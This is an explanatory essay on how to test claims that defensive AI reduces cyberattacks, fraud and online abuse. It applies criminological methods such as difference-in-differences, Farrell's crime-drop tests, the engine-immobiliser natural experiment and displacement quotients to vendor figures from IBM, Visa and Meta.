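# Testing claims that defensive AI reduces cyberattacks, fraud and abuse

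## What the claims say and what would test them

Defensive AI is software that uses machine learning to find, block or repair the causes of digital harm. Banks use it to stop suspicious payments, companies to spot intruders in their networks, and social media platforms to remove abusive accounts and images. The firms that sell or run these tools, and some governments, publish figures for the harm the tools prevent. These figures are hard to test because a prevented crime usually leaves no record. Criminologists face the same problem when a police chief credits a new patrol for a year with little crime, and many of their methods apply here.

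Three announcements from 2026 show what the claims look like. On cyberattacks, IBM (2026), which sells security software, reported in July that companies using AI and automation in their security operations "cut breach costs" by almost $2 million on average. On fraud, Visa's chief risk officer for Europe, Capezza (2026), in *Visa announces latest milestone for pioneering Scam Disruption Unit*, put at $2.6 billion the fraud attempts that the unit had identified in a little over two years. On abuse, Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced on 4 December that it had worked with law enforcement to remove more than 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months, under a headline that mentions "enhanced detection". (Sextortion is blackmail over sexual images.)

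Each announcement implies a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, which nobody observed. If AI "cut" the cost of a breach, the breach cost less than it would have at the same company without the AI. Visa's $2.6 billion matters to the extent that some of the money would otherwise have left people's accounts. Meta's 1.8 million accounts matter to the extent that blackmailers would have used them on victims whom they then failed to reach by other means.

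### From capability to outcome

A defensive AI tool has some capability, such as recognising a phishing email or finding a flaw in code. In use, it produces outputs, such as alerts, blocks and discovered flaws. Outcomes are what happens to victims, such as breaches, losses and injuries. Success at one step may not lead to success at the next, because a tool can raise alerts that nobody reads or find a flaw that no attacker would have used.

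Even capability is hard to measure. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. How effective the defending agents were depended on how success was defined, and under operational constraints attackers and defenders performed about equally. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, reviewed 151 works and found similarly inconsistent results for software that detects intruders. One comparison ranks random forest, a method that pools the votes of many decision trees, above two kinds of neural network, with 99.9% accuracy against 98%. Two other comparisons each rank a different neural network first. Le attributes the inconsistency more to the studies' design than to the algorithms.

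Most public claims cover only outputs. Microsoft (2026) gives daily averages of 5.2 billion emails screened and 4.7 million new malware files blocked. According to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026), Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide in the first half of 2026 and detected more than 97% of them before a user reported them. If a count like this doubles next year, attackers may have sent twice as much, the detector may have caught a larger share, or the company may have lowered its threshold and acted on innocent material. The 97% is a share of what Meta found, so it leaves out whatever Meta missed. Meta also publishes prevalence, an estimate of how much violating content people still see, which comes closer to measuring an outcome (Meta, *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps*,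 2026).

IBM's claim does concern an outcome, money lost, but it has a different weakness. The Ponemon Institute, which conducted the research, studied 602 organisations that had all suffered a breach, so the results cannot show that AI prevented breaches. The average cost per breach can also mislead. If a tool stops all the small, cheap intrusions and none of the large ones, the companies that use it will report a higher average cost per breach than similar companies without it, even though they lost less money in total. A tool that only made small breaches more common would appear to save money because it would lower the average.

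### Counterfactual, comparator and uplift

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people or systems without the tool. TechTarget's *Calculating the ROI of AI in cybersecurity*, a guide for security managers, says that when no breach occurs it is nearly impossible to prove that AI prevented one. That is true for one company in one year. Across a thousand companies, a good comparison group can show how many breaches they would have had on average without the tool, which is all most buyers and regulators need, even if nobody can say which companies avoided a breach because of it.

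Claims that a defense prevented a single attack can only be hedged, and the hedges tend to get lost. In May 2026 Google disclosed that criminals had planned a wide-scale attack with a zero-day exploit, a way into software through a flaw that its maker has not yet had the chance to fix. Google believes the criminals developed the exploit with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says the discovery "may have prevented" the attack. The headline of The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reads "It stopped the attack before it started." The headline may be right, but the criminals might also have bungled the attack or switched to another flaw the following week.

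"Without the tool" is also ambiguous unless the claim names a comparator, the defence that would have been used instead. Suppose a bank faces 100 fraud attempts. With no defence, all 100 succeed. The bank's old rules let 20 through, a cheaper rival product lets 13 through, and the new AI tool lets 10 through. The seller can truthfully say that the tool stops 90 frauds, but it stops only 10 more than the old rules and 3 more than the rival. Defensive uplift, the improvement in a defender's results due to the AI tool, is the last of these figures, because a bank that turned down the tool would buy the next best product rather than switch off its defences.

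Writers on AI risk already apply this standard to attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the documents in which AI developers set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to handle as usual. One framework's threshold concerns "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for a moderately skilled hacker, so help that the hacker could have found with a search engine does not count. The evaluation also describes measuring uplift with controlled trials that compare a group using the model with a group working without it, and it criticizes the framework for not specifying how much uplift counts as "material".

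*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses the idea as a ratio, the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the baseline probability. For defence, the equivalent ratio is the probability that an attack succeeds against the tool divided by the probability that it succeeds against the next best defence. For the invented bank, this is 10 divided by 13, or about 0.77, so the tool cuts successful fraud by 23%. That is the same result as three fewer frauds in a hundred, though a seller will prefer to quote the 23%, and both figures are far below 90%.

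### What distorts the comparison

Selection bias arises when those who adopt a tool already differed from those who did not. PYMNTS's *59% of Firms With AI Fraud Defenses Stop Losses Before They Start* (2026) reports that companies with three or more AI tools are nearly twice as likely as companies without AI to stop at least 90% of fraud attempts. A company that can run three AI tools probably also has more staff, cleaner records and a bigger budget, any of which would help stop fraud without AI. Comparisons between towns that buy licence-plate cameras for their police and towns that don't may have the same problem.

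Displacement occurs when defending one target moves harm to another target, place, time or method. Visa (2026) reports that stronger network security is pushing criminals to trick people into authorising payments. The Dutch payment processor Adyen similarly warns that overall declines in payments crime hide a shift to forms that are harder to spot (Adams, 2026, *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found*).

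Harm can also decline among targets that the measure never covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. When an AI tool finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker repairs it, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who don't use the tool. Comparing the tool's users with non-users then understates its effect.

Self-reporting is a problem because the party that counts the harm often gains from the count. In an article by Mastercard (2026), which sells fraud tools, 83% of industry leaders say that AI has reduced false alarms and customer losses, but this figure measures the opinions of people who chose the tools. Official figures can also mix measured amounts with estimates. PYMNTS's *US Treasury* reports the department's announcement that a technology-driven approach had helped it "prevent and recover" more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments.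 Auditors can trace recovered money through an account, but prevented loss is an estimate, as auditors of savings in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, had to keep in mind.

### A worked example

Suppose one group of banks installs an AI fraud tool and another does not, with each group's losses in the year before set at 100.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
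|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with the tool | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Other banks | 100 | 85 | −15 |

The press release will report a 20% cut in losses. But losses also fell by 15% at banks that had no tool, perhaps because the police broke up a gang or because shoppers grew warier. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the untreated group from the change in the treated group, so the estimated effect of the tool is −20 − (−15) = −5 points, a quarter of the headline figure. TechTarget advises managers to record baselines before switching on any AI and then track improvement. That is worth doing, but a manager at one of the adopting banks who did only that would attribute the full 20% drop to the tool.

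The 5 is correct only if, without the tool, losses at the adopting banks would have changed by as much as they did at the other banks. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can check it directly, because nobody observed what the adopting banks would have lost without the tool, so analysts look at earlier years instead. If the two groups' losses rose and fell together for five years before the purchase, the assumption is more believable, though something else could still have affected only one group in the year being measured.

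A common problem with comparing the change in losses at banks that adopt a fraud tool with the change at banks that don't is that banks tend to buy these tools after a bad year, and bad years are often followed by ordinary ones. Suppose adopters' losses fall from 100 to 80 while the other banks' losses fall from 100 to 85. The comparison credits the tool with a reduction of 5. But if the adopters' losses would have fallen to 78 without the tool, it increased them by 2. The estimate can also depend on starting levels. If the adopters' losses had fallen from 200 to 160 instead, an analyst who assumes equal falls in money would expect 185 without the tool and credit it with a reduction of 25. An analyst who assumes equal percentage falls would expect 170 and credit it with 10. Data from those two years cannot show which assumption is right.

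Displacement and diffusion also distort the estimate in the example, because they change losses in the comparison group. Suppose the groups are the same size and losses at both would have fallen to 82 if no bank had bought the tool. The tool brings the adopters down to 80, and the fraudsters it turns away push the other banks up to 85. These are the numbers in the table, so difference-in-differences still gives a saving of 5 points. But the adopters really save 2, the other banks lose 3 more than they would have, and total losses are 1 higher than they would have been without the tool. Now suppose losses at both would have fallen only to 90, and the tool made some fraudsters give up altogether, which reduced losses at the other banks too. The table is the same, but the tool saved 15 points in all, three times what the method reports. So an evaluator needs to know where the attackers went,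 which can't be worked out from the banks' own totals.

### Why a medicine is easier to test

Testing a defence against attackers differs from testing a drug because attackers can deliberately change their methods. Bacteria also evolve resistance, but over many generations and without intent, whereas a fraudster can try a new trick the same afternoon. Michael Jabbara, a senior vice president at Visa, told the trade paper *American Banker* in "Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud" that "we're forcing adversaries to change the game". If he is right, a result from last year measures a defence against methods that attackers have since abandoned. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is more hopeful about the long run. It predicts that attackers will find new ways to evade notice but that defenders will still win a decisive advantage, because they control their own networks and can, with enough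 investment, watch every part of them. The weak point is the condition about investment. The same paper raises the question of how far the gains of leading organisations carry over to those that lag behind, and a tool that works for a large bank with a full security team may do little for a small hospital.

Serious events are also rare, so even a large effect is hard to detect. Suppose 2% of companies suffer a serious breach in a year and a tool halves that to 1%. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 2,300 companies with the tool and 2,300 without it, for a full year. Few security studies are nearly that large.

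Unequal breach costs make it harder to compare how well groups are defended. If 99 breaches cost $1 million each and one costs $500 million, the average is about $6 million, but without the largest breach it is $1 million. Whichever group contains the $500 million breach will look badly defended, whatever tools it used. Counting breaches instead of dollars gives a steadier number but ignores most of the money lost.

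A drug maker must generally submit trial results to a regulator before selling a drug, while a company can sell a fraud filter without running a trial. The records needed to tell whether the filter works are held by the bank, the platform or the vendor, which have reasons to keep them private, some of them good. Le cites an early analysis that called security inside firms an unusually sensitive research subject and mainly described its own failed attempt to collect evidence. Even full access to the records would leave a gap, because no one can observe whether a payment the bank blocked was fraudulent. The usual remedy for this problem, known as selective labels, is to let through a random share of the cases that would otherwise be blocked, which few banks will do willingly.

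### What rests on these figures

Organisations use these claims to decide what to spend on security. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes IBM's annual study as the one that security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget". eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* reports savings of $1.93 million per breach and a response 65 days faster with extensive use of security AI. Fear of AI is also leading organisations to plan more spending. IBM reports that in a follow-up survey in May 2026, 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced models can do in cyberattacks, compared with 64% that had planned to do so after suffering a breach of their own.

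Claims of prevention also help justify wider surveillance powers. PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026) reports that five banks in Singapore have begun pooling transaction data to identify scams. Innocent customers lose some privacy as a result, and whether that is fair depends on how many scams the pooling stops that the banks would have missed on their own.

The question is most acute when developers decide who can use the most powerful AI models, because a model that can find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Developers have to weigh these effects against each other, as in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a frontier model. If a developer overestimates the benefit to defenders, it helps attackers while doing little for defenders. If it underestimates that benefit and holds the model back, flaws that defenders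 could have fixed stay open.

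## How criminologists explain falling crime

Criminologists have already had to sort through rival claims of credit for a large fall in crime. In most rich countries crime rose for decades after the Second World War and then, from about the early 1990s, fell by half or more. According to *The East Asian crime drop?*, car theft in the United States fell by 78% between 1991 and 2012, and household crime in England and Wales fell by nearly two thirds between 1993 and 2012. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and much of Europe had similar falls, though not all at the same time. Much of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people whether they have been victims, so the fall is not just a result of changes in how the police record crime.

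Almost nobody had predicted the fall in crime, but researchers soon offered many explanations, including prisons, police numbers, legal abortion, unleaded petrol, immigration, low inflation and the end of the crack cocaine epidemic. Some credited stricter gun laws, and others laws that let more people carry concealed guns.

In *Understanding Why Crime Fell in the 1990s* (2004), the American economist Steven Levitt concluded that four of ten explanations for the US fall mattered. He attributed about a third of the fall to the growth of the prison population and between a tenth and a fifth to larger police forces. He attributed roughly a quarter to a third to legal abortion, on the theory that fewer children were born into circumstances that often lead to crime. He estimated that the fading of crack explained about 15% of the fall in homicide but little of the fall in other crimes. Levitt gave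 almost no credit to the strong economy, changes in the population's age, new policing strategies, gun control, concealed-weapons laws or the death penalty.

Levitt got these shares by multiplying how much each factor changed during the 1990s by other studies' estimates of how strongly crime responds to it. Police numbers per head rose by about 14%. If a 10% rise in police cuts crime by 4%, the extra officers cut it by 5% to 6%. The arithmetic is reasonable, but the accuracy of each share depends on the response rate used. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Contemporary Crime Trends Puzzle*, Baumer set out to assess most of the major factors together, which he said earlier research had not done.

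Legalised abortion is the most disputed explanation on Levitt's list. He and John Donohue, who proposed it together, still defend it. In a passage quoted in *Abortion crime controversy update* (2024), they point out that crime began falling sooner in the five states that legalised abortion before the rest of the country. This is a good kind of evidence because it links the timing of the effect to the timing of the cause. But the theory also implies that crime should have fallen first among people born after legalisation, and older offenders were committing fewer crimes too.

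### Farrell's tests

Canada's experience is hard to reconcile with most of Levitt's list. Its crime rates fell almost in step with those of the United States, but the American criminologist Franklin Zimring pointed out that Canada in the 1990s did not imprison more people, hire more police per head or have anything close to the American economic boom. Most researchers had not looked abroad. Even among studies of youth crime, Oberwittler and Svensson (2025) found that nearly all covered a single country.

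In *Five tests for a theory of the crime drop* (2013), the criminologist Graham Farrell turned objections like Zimring's into a checklist and applied it to fifteen explanations. He looked for explanations that conflict with facts most researchers accept, and did not try to estimate each explanation's share of the drop in crime.

His preliminary empirical test eliminates explanations that earlier research has already undermined. The strong economy fails it, along with the other four tests.

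An explanation passes the cross-national test only if it works in more than one country. The end of the crack epidemic might explain why violence fell in American cities, but crime also fell in countries that had no similar epidemic.

Under the prior crime increase test, an explanation for the fall in crime must also be consistent with the earlier rises. American imprisonment rose steadily for forty years, while violent crime rose, fell, rose again and then fell sharply. Anyone who attributes the final fall to prisons has to explain why prisons did not prevent the earlier rises.

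Some crimes rose while the rest fell, and an explanation passes the e-crime and phone theft test only if it is compatible with both trends. Americans reported 3.1 million stolen smartphones in 2013, for example, nearly twice as many as the year before. If abortion or cleaner air had left fewer young people inclined to steal, it is hard to see why phone thefts rose so sharply.

To pass the variable trajectories test, an explanation must account for why the timing of the fall differs between countries and between crimes. In the United States, burglary and theft had been falling for about two decades before car theft and violence began their steep decline. In England and Wales, homicide kept rising until 2002. A cause that affects a whole generation, such as childhood lead poisoning, should have produced a more even pattern.

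Of the fifteen explanations, all except improved security failed at least two tests. Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni (2014) then reviewed seventeen explanations in *Why the Crime Drop?*, using all but the preliminary test, and sixteen failed at least one. They consider passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

Farrell and colleagues accept that the police can reduce crime, particularly by concentrating on the places where most of it happens. But they reject policing as the cause of the national fall, because the new methods arrived after crime had started to drop, and crime also dropped in cities that had not adopted them. A fraud filter could likewise work well at the banks that use it but account for little of a national fall in fraud.

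### Security and its signatures

According to the security hypothesis, crime fell because better locks, alarms and other devices made it harder to commit. This easily explains the exceptions. Phones and the internet gave thieves new opportunities while cars and houses were becoming harder to break into, and countries adopted different security devices at different times.

An explanation this flexible needs more evidence than a match between two trends. Supporters of the hypothesis look for "data signatures", patterns that should appear in the records if a particular device caused the fall. Better front-door locks, for instance, should reduce burglaries through forced doors but not those through doors left open.

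Using the national crime survey for England and Wales, Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues (2017) found in *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis* that the fall in burglary in the 1990s was entirely in forced entries. Burglaries by other means, such as using a key or talking one's way in, did not fall at first. If burglars had become fewer or less willing, both kinds should have declined. Security spread widely over the same period. Just under half of households had window locks in 1992, and 87% had them by 2009/10. The share with no security at all fell from about 18% to 5%, though partly because the survey began to ask about more devices.

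Households that still had no security also faced a growing risk relative to everyone else. That fits the hypothesis but is weaker evidence, because these households may differ in other ways, such as being poorer or living in areas with more burglary.

Attempted crimes provide further evidence about why crime fell. Farrell (2016), in *Attempted Crime and the Crime Drop*, used the same survey to compare successful and failed break-ins. Between 1993 and 1997, completed burglaries fell by 21% but attempts by only 2.1%. Between 1993 and 1995, thefts of vehicles fell by 8%, while failed attempts to steal vehicles or their contents rose by 3%. Farrell interprets this to mean that thieves kept trying and failing for a few years, then gave up. If they had lost interest for some other reason, attempts should have fallen at the same time as completed crimes.

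Several other patterns in car theft also fit the security explanation. The average age of stolen cars rose because newer cars had better security. Joyriding fell faster than theft for resale, as one would expect if security devices deter teenagers more than professionals. Farrell and Brown (2015) report that vehicle theft fell somewhat earlier among people with higher incomes, who replace old cars sooner. A rival explanation might account for one of these patterns, but it would be hard to explain all of them that way.

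### The engine immobiliser

The best evidence for the hypothesis concerns engine immobilisers, which prevent hot-wiring by blocking a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition. In 1995 the European Union required them in all new passenger cars sold from October 1998, and manufacturers began fitting them before the deadline. In the Netherlands the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

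The economists van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, treated this as a natural experiment, an event that assigns a measure for reasons largely unrelated to the outcome. Whether a car had the device depended mainly on when it was built, not on how cautious its owner was or how often cars like it were stolen. Selection bias is therefore much less of a problem than in a comparison of people who bought alarms with people who did not.

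They used records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 and studied 24 models, with this equation:

ln(theft rate) = β × (share of cars with an immobiliser) + effects of calendar year, car's age, model and year of manufacture + error

The added effects adjust for other reasons why theft rates differ. The calendar-year effect accounts for anything that affected all cars at once, such as a police campaign, and the age effect accounts for thieves preferring cars of certain ages. The immobiliser's effect, β, can be separated from the effect of the year of manufacture because different models got immobilisers in different years.

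Van Ours and Vollaard's working paper estimated the immobiliser's coefficient, β, at −0.72. But thieves had also turned to older cars without the device, which made the protected cars look better by comparison. Once the equation allowed for this, the coefficient was +0.26 for the older cars and −0.46 for the immobiliser. The working paper reports these results as a 72% reduction, a 26% increase and a net reduction of 46%. Because the equation uses logarithms, though, −0.72 corresponds to a fall of 51%, and −0.46 to a fall of 37%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2016), puts the net reduction at 40%.

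Even with the smaller figure, immobilisers cost less than the thefts they prevent. Preventing one theft takes 34 cars with immobilisers at €50 each, or €1,700 in total. The economists collected estimates from other studies, which put the cost of a vehicle theft to society at €5,000 to €12,000.

The device's effect was about twice as large for small, cheap cars as for the rest, and for executive cars it was too small to distinguish from zero. Van Ours and Vollaard suggest that it stopped people who wanted a quick ride home more than it stopped professional thieves. After about ten years, thieves learned to start cars by reprogramming their electronics, which a study of the device's first year would have missed.

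In Australia and Canada, car theft fell earlier in the regions that introduced immobilisers earlier. Western Australia began subsidising them in 1997 and made them compulsory after voluntary take-up slowed in 1999 (Potter and Thomas, *Engine Immobilisers*). A British Home Office study summarised by Russell Webster compared countries where immobilisers became standard at different rates and found little effect on total car theft until most cars had one. If defensive AI behaves similarly, a small national effect soon after launch would not prove that the tool has failed.

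*The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) compared US vehicles with immobilisers to a matched group without them. Thefts of the protected vehicles fell by 80% relative to the others.

### Objections to the security hypothesis

The people who designed the tests favour the explanation that passes them, and applying the tests takes more judgement than a table of passes and failures suggests. In the results table of *Five tests for a theory of the crime drop*, the strong economy explanation fails the cross-national test. A year later Farrell and colleagues let it pass, since many rich countries had strong economies in the 1990s. They also assumed that the explanation based on changes in the population's age passed the prior crime increase test, but Farrell and Tilley (2026) mark it as a failure in *Crime opportunity theory*. Both explanations fail other tests either way.

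The tests also favour one large cause over several small ones. An explanation that applies only in the United States cannot account for falling crime in Canada, but it could account for part of the American fall. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded in 2014 that higher imprisonment may have reduced crime, though probably not by much. Farrell's side can reply that if American policies had made a large difference, American crime should have fallen much further than Canadian crime. That is a good reason to doubt Levitt's estimate that prisons account for a third of the fall, but it does not show that they had no effect.

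Another worry is that the hypothesis could explain any change in crime. Farrell and Tilley define a crime opportunity as any situation in which the benefits of committing a crime outweigh the costs. On that definition, any change in crime implies a matching change in opportunities. Prisons and police patrols also reduce opportunities, since they raise the costs to the offender. The data signatures address this worry because they could have contradicted the hypothesis. If unforced burglaries had fallen as fast as forced ones, the case for locks would have failed.

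Violence is harder to explain, since car immobilisers do not prevent fights. Farrell and Tilley argue that many young people start offending by stealing cars and burgling houses, so when these crimes became difficult, fewer people went on to violent ones. The sharp fall in robbery arrests among American teenagers fits this argument. But Farrell and Tilley acknowledge that important research remains to be done, including on domestic violence and on whether security directly reduced robberies of banks and shops.

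Some sceptics have asked whether criminals moved online. Farrell and Tilley reply that cybercrime took off in the 2000s, years after crime had begun to fall in many countries. That timing rules out cybercrime as the cause of the original fall, but not later movement between offline and online crime.

The largest claims for security still go beyond the evidence for any one device. Farrell and Tilley write that improved security caused all of the fall in vehicle theft across high-income countries. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that only about a third of American cars had immobilisers in 2010, two decades after the device reached the market. If those cars had an average risk of theft and immobilisers cut that risk by 80%, total thefts would fall by about 27%, far less than the actual drop. Part of the gap may be due to manufacturers putting security into the models thieves preferred, and to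 the effect of other devices. But a strong result for one device in one group of cars does not establish the cause of a national decline. Tseloni and colleagues cite a similar case in the Netherlands, where a rule on burglar-proof doors and windows cut the burglary risk of new homes by 26% but contributed only a net 5% to the overall fall.

### Questions for a defensive AI claim

With small changes, the tests and signatures can be applied to any claim that an AI tool made attacks or fraud fall:

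1. Did harm also fall where the tool was absent? If fraud fell as fast at banks without the tool, the seller has to show that the tool protected them too.
2. Did the fall begin before deployment? A tool that a company switched on in June cannot have caused an improvement that started in January.
3. Does the timing follow the rollout? Countries, branches or products that got the tool first should improve first, and the effect should grow as coverage does.
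4. Does the fall appear in the kind of attack that the tool can stop? An email filter should reduce fraud that begins with an email and leave telephone scams alone. For a while, attempts may hold steady while successes drop.
5. Can the same cause explain harms that rose? A tool that checks card payments can coexist with a rise in scams by bank transfer. If a company says that AI has discouraged criminals in general, a rise of that kind counts against it.

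IBM's 2025 study of data breaches is a good test case. It put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million, down from $4.88 million the year before, the first fall in five years. IBM attributed the fall to companies containing breaches faster, which it credited to AI-powered defences.

Breach costs moved almost exactly together at companies that used security AI extensively and companies that used none. In IBM's 2025 study, breaches cost the first group about $1.9 million less than the second, and in the 2024 study the gap was $1.88 million. Difference-in-differences would therefore attribute only about $20,000 of the $440,000 fall in costs to AI. This calculation is rough because IBM studies a different set of companies each year, but IBM's own comparison of the two years has the same weakness.

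AI could also have lowered the average if many more companies had adopted it. At a saving of $1.9 million each, about 23% of all companies would have had to go from no AI to extensive use within a year to produce the fall. The share of extensive users was about a third in both studies, so adoption was far too slow.

The timing is also weak evidence. The average cost was $4.45 million in the 2023 study, so the drop in the 2025 study only reversed the previous year's rise. Costs also don't follow the speed of containment. The average time to find and contain a breach fell from 277 days in the 2023 study to 258 in 2024 and 241 in 2025, while the average cost rose by 10% in 2024 and then fell by 9% in 2025.

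The harm in IBM's claim is a better match for what the software should reduce. Software that detects intruders should shorten breaches, and heavy users of AI did contain theirs faster, though selection bias could also explain that.

The average cost in the United States, meanwhile, rose by 9% to a record $10.22 million. IBM attributed this partly to higher regulatory fines, a plausible cause that no intrusion detector would prevent. If factors unrelated to AI can raise the average by 9% in one country, they could also have lowered it by 9% worldwide. AI may well save money for the companies that use it, but IBM's figures give little reason to think that it caused the 2025 fall.

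## Displacement: where blocked attackers go

Even if an AI tool stops every attack its seller says it does, total harm may stay the same, because the attackers may find other victims. Criminologists distinguish six forms of displacement, and each has a digital counterpart.

| What changes | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Burglars move to the next neighbourhood | Fraudsters move to a bank, platform or country without the tool |
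| Time | Thieves wait until the patrol has gone | Intruders strike at weekends, when fewer analysts read the alerts |
| Target | Thieves pick cars without immobilisers | Hackers attack a company's small suppliers instead of the company |
| Method | Burglars use the front door instead of the back | Scammers phone their victims instead of emailing them |
| Offence | Burglars take up shoplifting | Card thieves take up fake investment schemes |
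| Offender | A new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner | A new gang takes over the customers of a criminal service that the police shut down |

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, does not count new offenders taking over from arrested ones as a type of displacement. He calls this replacement, since the arrested dealer has not moved anywhere. The distinction matters for tools that ban accounts, because a platform may be right that the people it banned never came back even though newcomers are doing the same harm.

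Guerette also separates benign displacement, which leaves less harm than before, from malign displacement, which leaves more. A robber's switch to petty theft is benign. If a spam filter pushed fraudsters from mass emails to long phone calls with lonely pensioners, the displacement would be malign, even if the number of scams fell.

### What the reviews found

The best-known evidence comes from Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They started with more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as locks and lighting that make a crime harder or riskier to commit. In 102 of these, the evaluators had looked for displacement or had published enough information for others to do so. Many had looked for several forms of displacement, which gave more than 570 checks. Displacement appeared in 26% of these checks,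 and a diffusion of benefits in 27%.

| Form | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Nearly half of the checks concerned location. In the other 300, displacement appeared 84 times (28%) and its opposite, diffusion, 52 times (17%). Digital attackers mostly change their targets and methods, so these figures are more relevant to them than the overall result, which people often cite as proof that displacement is no more likely than diffusion. They rest on fewer studies, however.

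The percentages are also rough. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each study contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*. The percentages reflect how often evaluators saw signs of displacement, not how much crime moved. Only 13 evaluations had enough data to estimate the amount, and in those, displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

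Later reviews used stronger methods and mostly covered policing. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) pooled 16 evaluations of patrols, crackdowns and similar efforts in small areas. Crime fell in the targeted areas, and the surrounding areas were at least as likely to benefit as to have crime displaced into them. Randomised experiments showed the same pattern. Displacement was also uncommon in 43 studies of measures that covered medium-sized or large areas. Guerette reports that in a British programme for deprived neighbourhoods, 23% of 383 surrounding zones showed a diffusion of benefits and 2% showed displacement.

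Most evaluators looked for displacement in areas next to the protected place and for less than two years, which limits what this evidence can show about fraud and hacking. Guerette concedes that offenders may move to another jurisdiction or to an offence that is hard to detect, and gives internet fraud as an example.

### Why displacement is usually partial

Guerette attributes displacement to the offender's motivation, familiarity with other targets, and opportunities within reach. A casual shoplifter will not cross town just because the local supermarket has hired a guard. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for *Burglars on Burglary* (1984), only 43% said they would look for another target after a failed attempt. Some took the failure as bad luck and gave up for the day.

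Crime that does move tends not to move far, because offenders know the streets near their homes and the routes they travel, and an unfamiliar street means more effort and risk. Familiarity also limits changes of method, since most offenders learn their methods from friends and have no others ready.

A measure can also reduce crime in places it doesn't cover. Offenders rarely know exactly where the measure begins and ends, so some avoid those places too. Others decide that the remaining targets aren't worth the trouble. After a police crackdown on street drug and prostitution markets in Jersey City, disorder also fell in the surrounding blocks.

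Displacement can also be delayed and still leave a large net reduction in crime. British evaluators found that after gates closed off the alleys behind houses, burglars eventually came in through the front more often, but total burglary in the area still fell substantially.

A professional fraud gang differs from the burglars in these studies on nearly every point. It works for money, often full time, and Guerette expects career offenders to displace more than opportunists. Distance doesn't limit it, and software lets it try ten thousand accounts in an afternoon, so one failure matters little. The theory that explains why burglary moved so little therefore predicts that online fraud will move more.

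A gang's skills still limit which crimes it can switch to. A gang that builds fake bank websites needs different scripts, helpers and ways to collect the money before it can run romance scams. Familiarity still matters online, but it depends on what attackers know how to do rather than how far they must travel. Generative AI may be weakening this limit, since a chatbot can write a convincing script in a language that nobody in the gang speaks.

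### The weighted displacement quotient

To judge how much of a gain has moved, an evaluator needs counts from three places: the defended channel, the neighbouring channel to which attackers might turn, and a control channel that neither the tool nor the displaced attackers touch. Bowers and Johnson (2003) combined these in the weighted displacement quotient. In the notation of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, it is

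WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

where R is the count in the defended channel, D the count in the neighbouring channel and C the count in the control, each before (b) and after (a) the measure. The bottom half is the defended channel's change relative to the control. The top half is the neighbour's change relative to the control.

Suppose a bank puts an AI filter on card payments. Card frauds fall from 100 to 70, frauds by bank transfer rise from 100 to 110, and frauds in the control group stay at 200.

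- Neighbour: 110/200 − 100/200 = 0.05
- Defended channel: 70/200 − 100/200 = −0.15
- WDQ: 0.05 ÷ −0.15 ≈ −0.33

A third of the gain moved to bank transfers. In general, a quotient above zero means that benefits spread, one between 0 and −1 means that some of the gain moved, and one below −1 means that the displacement was larger than the gain. A companion formula, the total net effect, gives the answer in crimes:

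TNE = [Rb × (Ca/Cb) − Ra] + [Db × (Ca/Cb) − Da]

Here it is 30 − 10, or 20 frauds prevented.

Both results depend heavily on the control. With the same bank data but a control that fell from 200 to 180, the bank should have expected 90 frauds in each channel without the filter. The filter would then have prevented 20 card frauds, but there would have been 20 more transfer frauds than expected, so the quotient would be −1 and the net effect zero.

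The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing applies the second formula to a rented-housing project in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The net effect is about 131 crimes prevented, 27 of them outside the treated area. The quotient is +0.26, so the spread of benefits added about a quarter to the direct gain.

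The quotient swings wildly when the defended channel barely changes, because its denominator is then close to zero. It is also unreliable when counts are small. A channel with about 100 frauds a period will often move by ten or more through chance alone, so the rise from 100 to 110 in the example is weak evidence of displacement.

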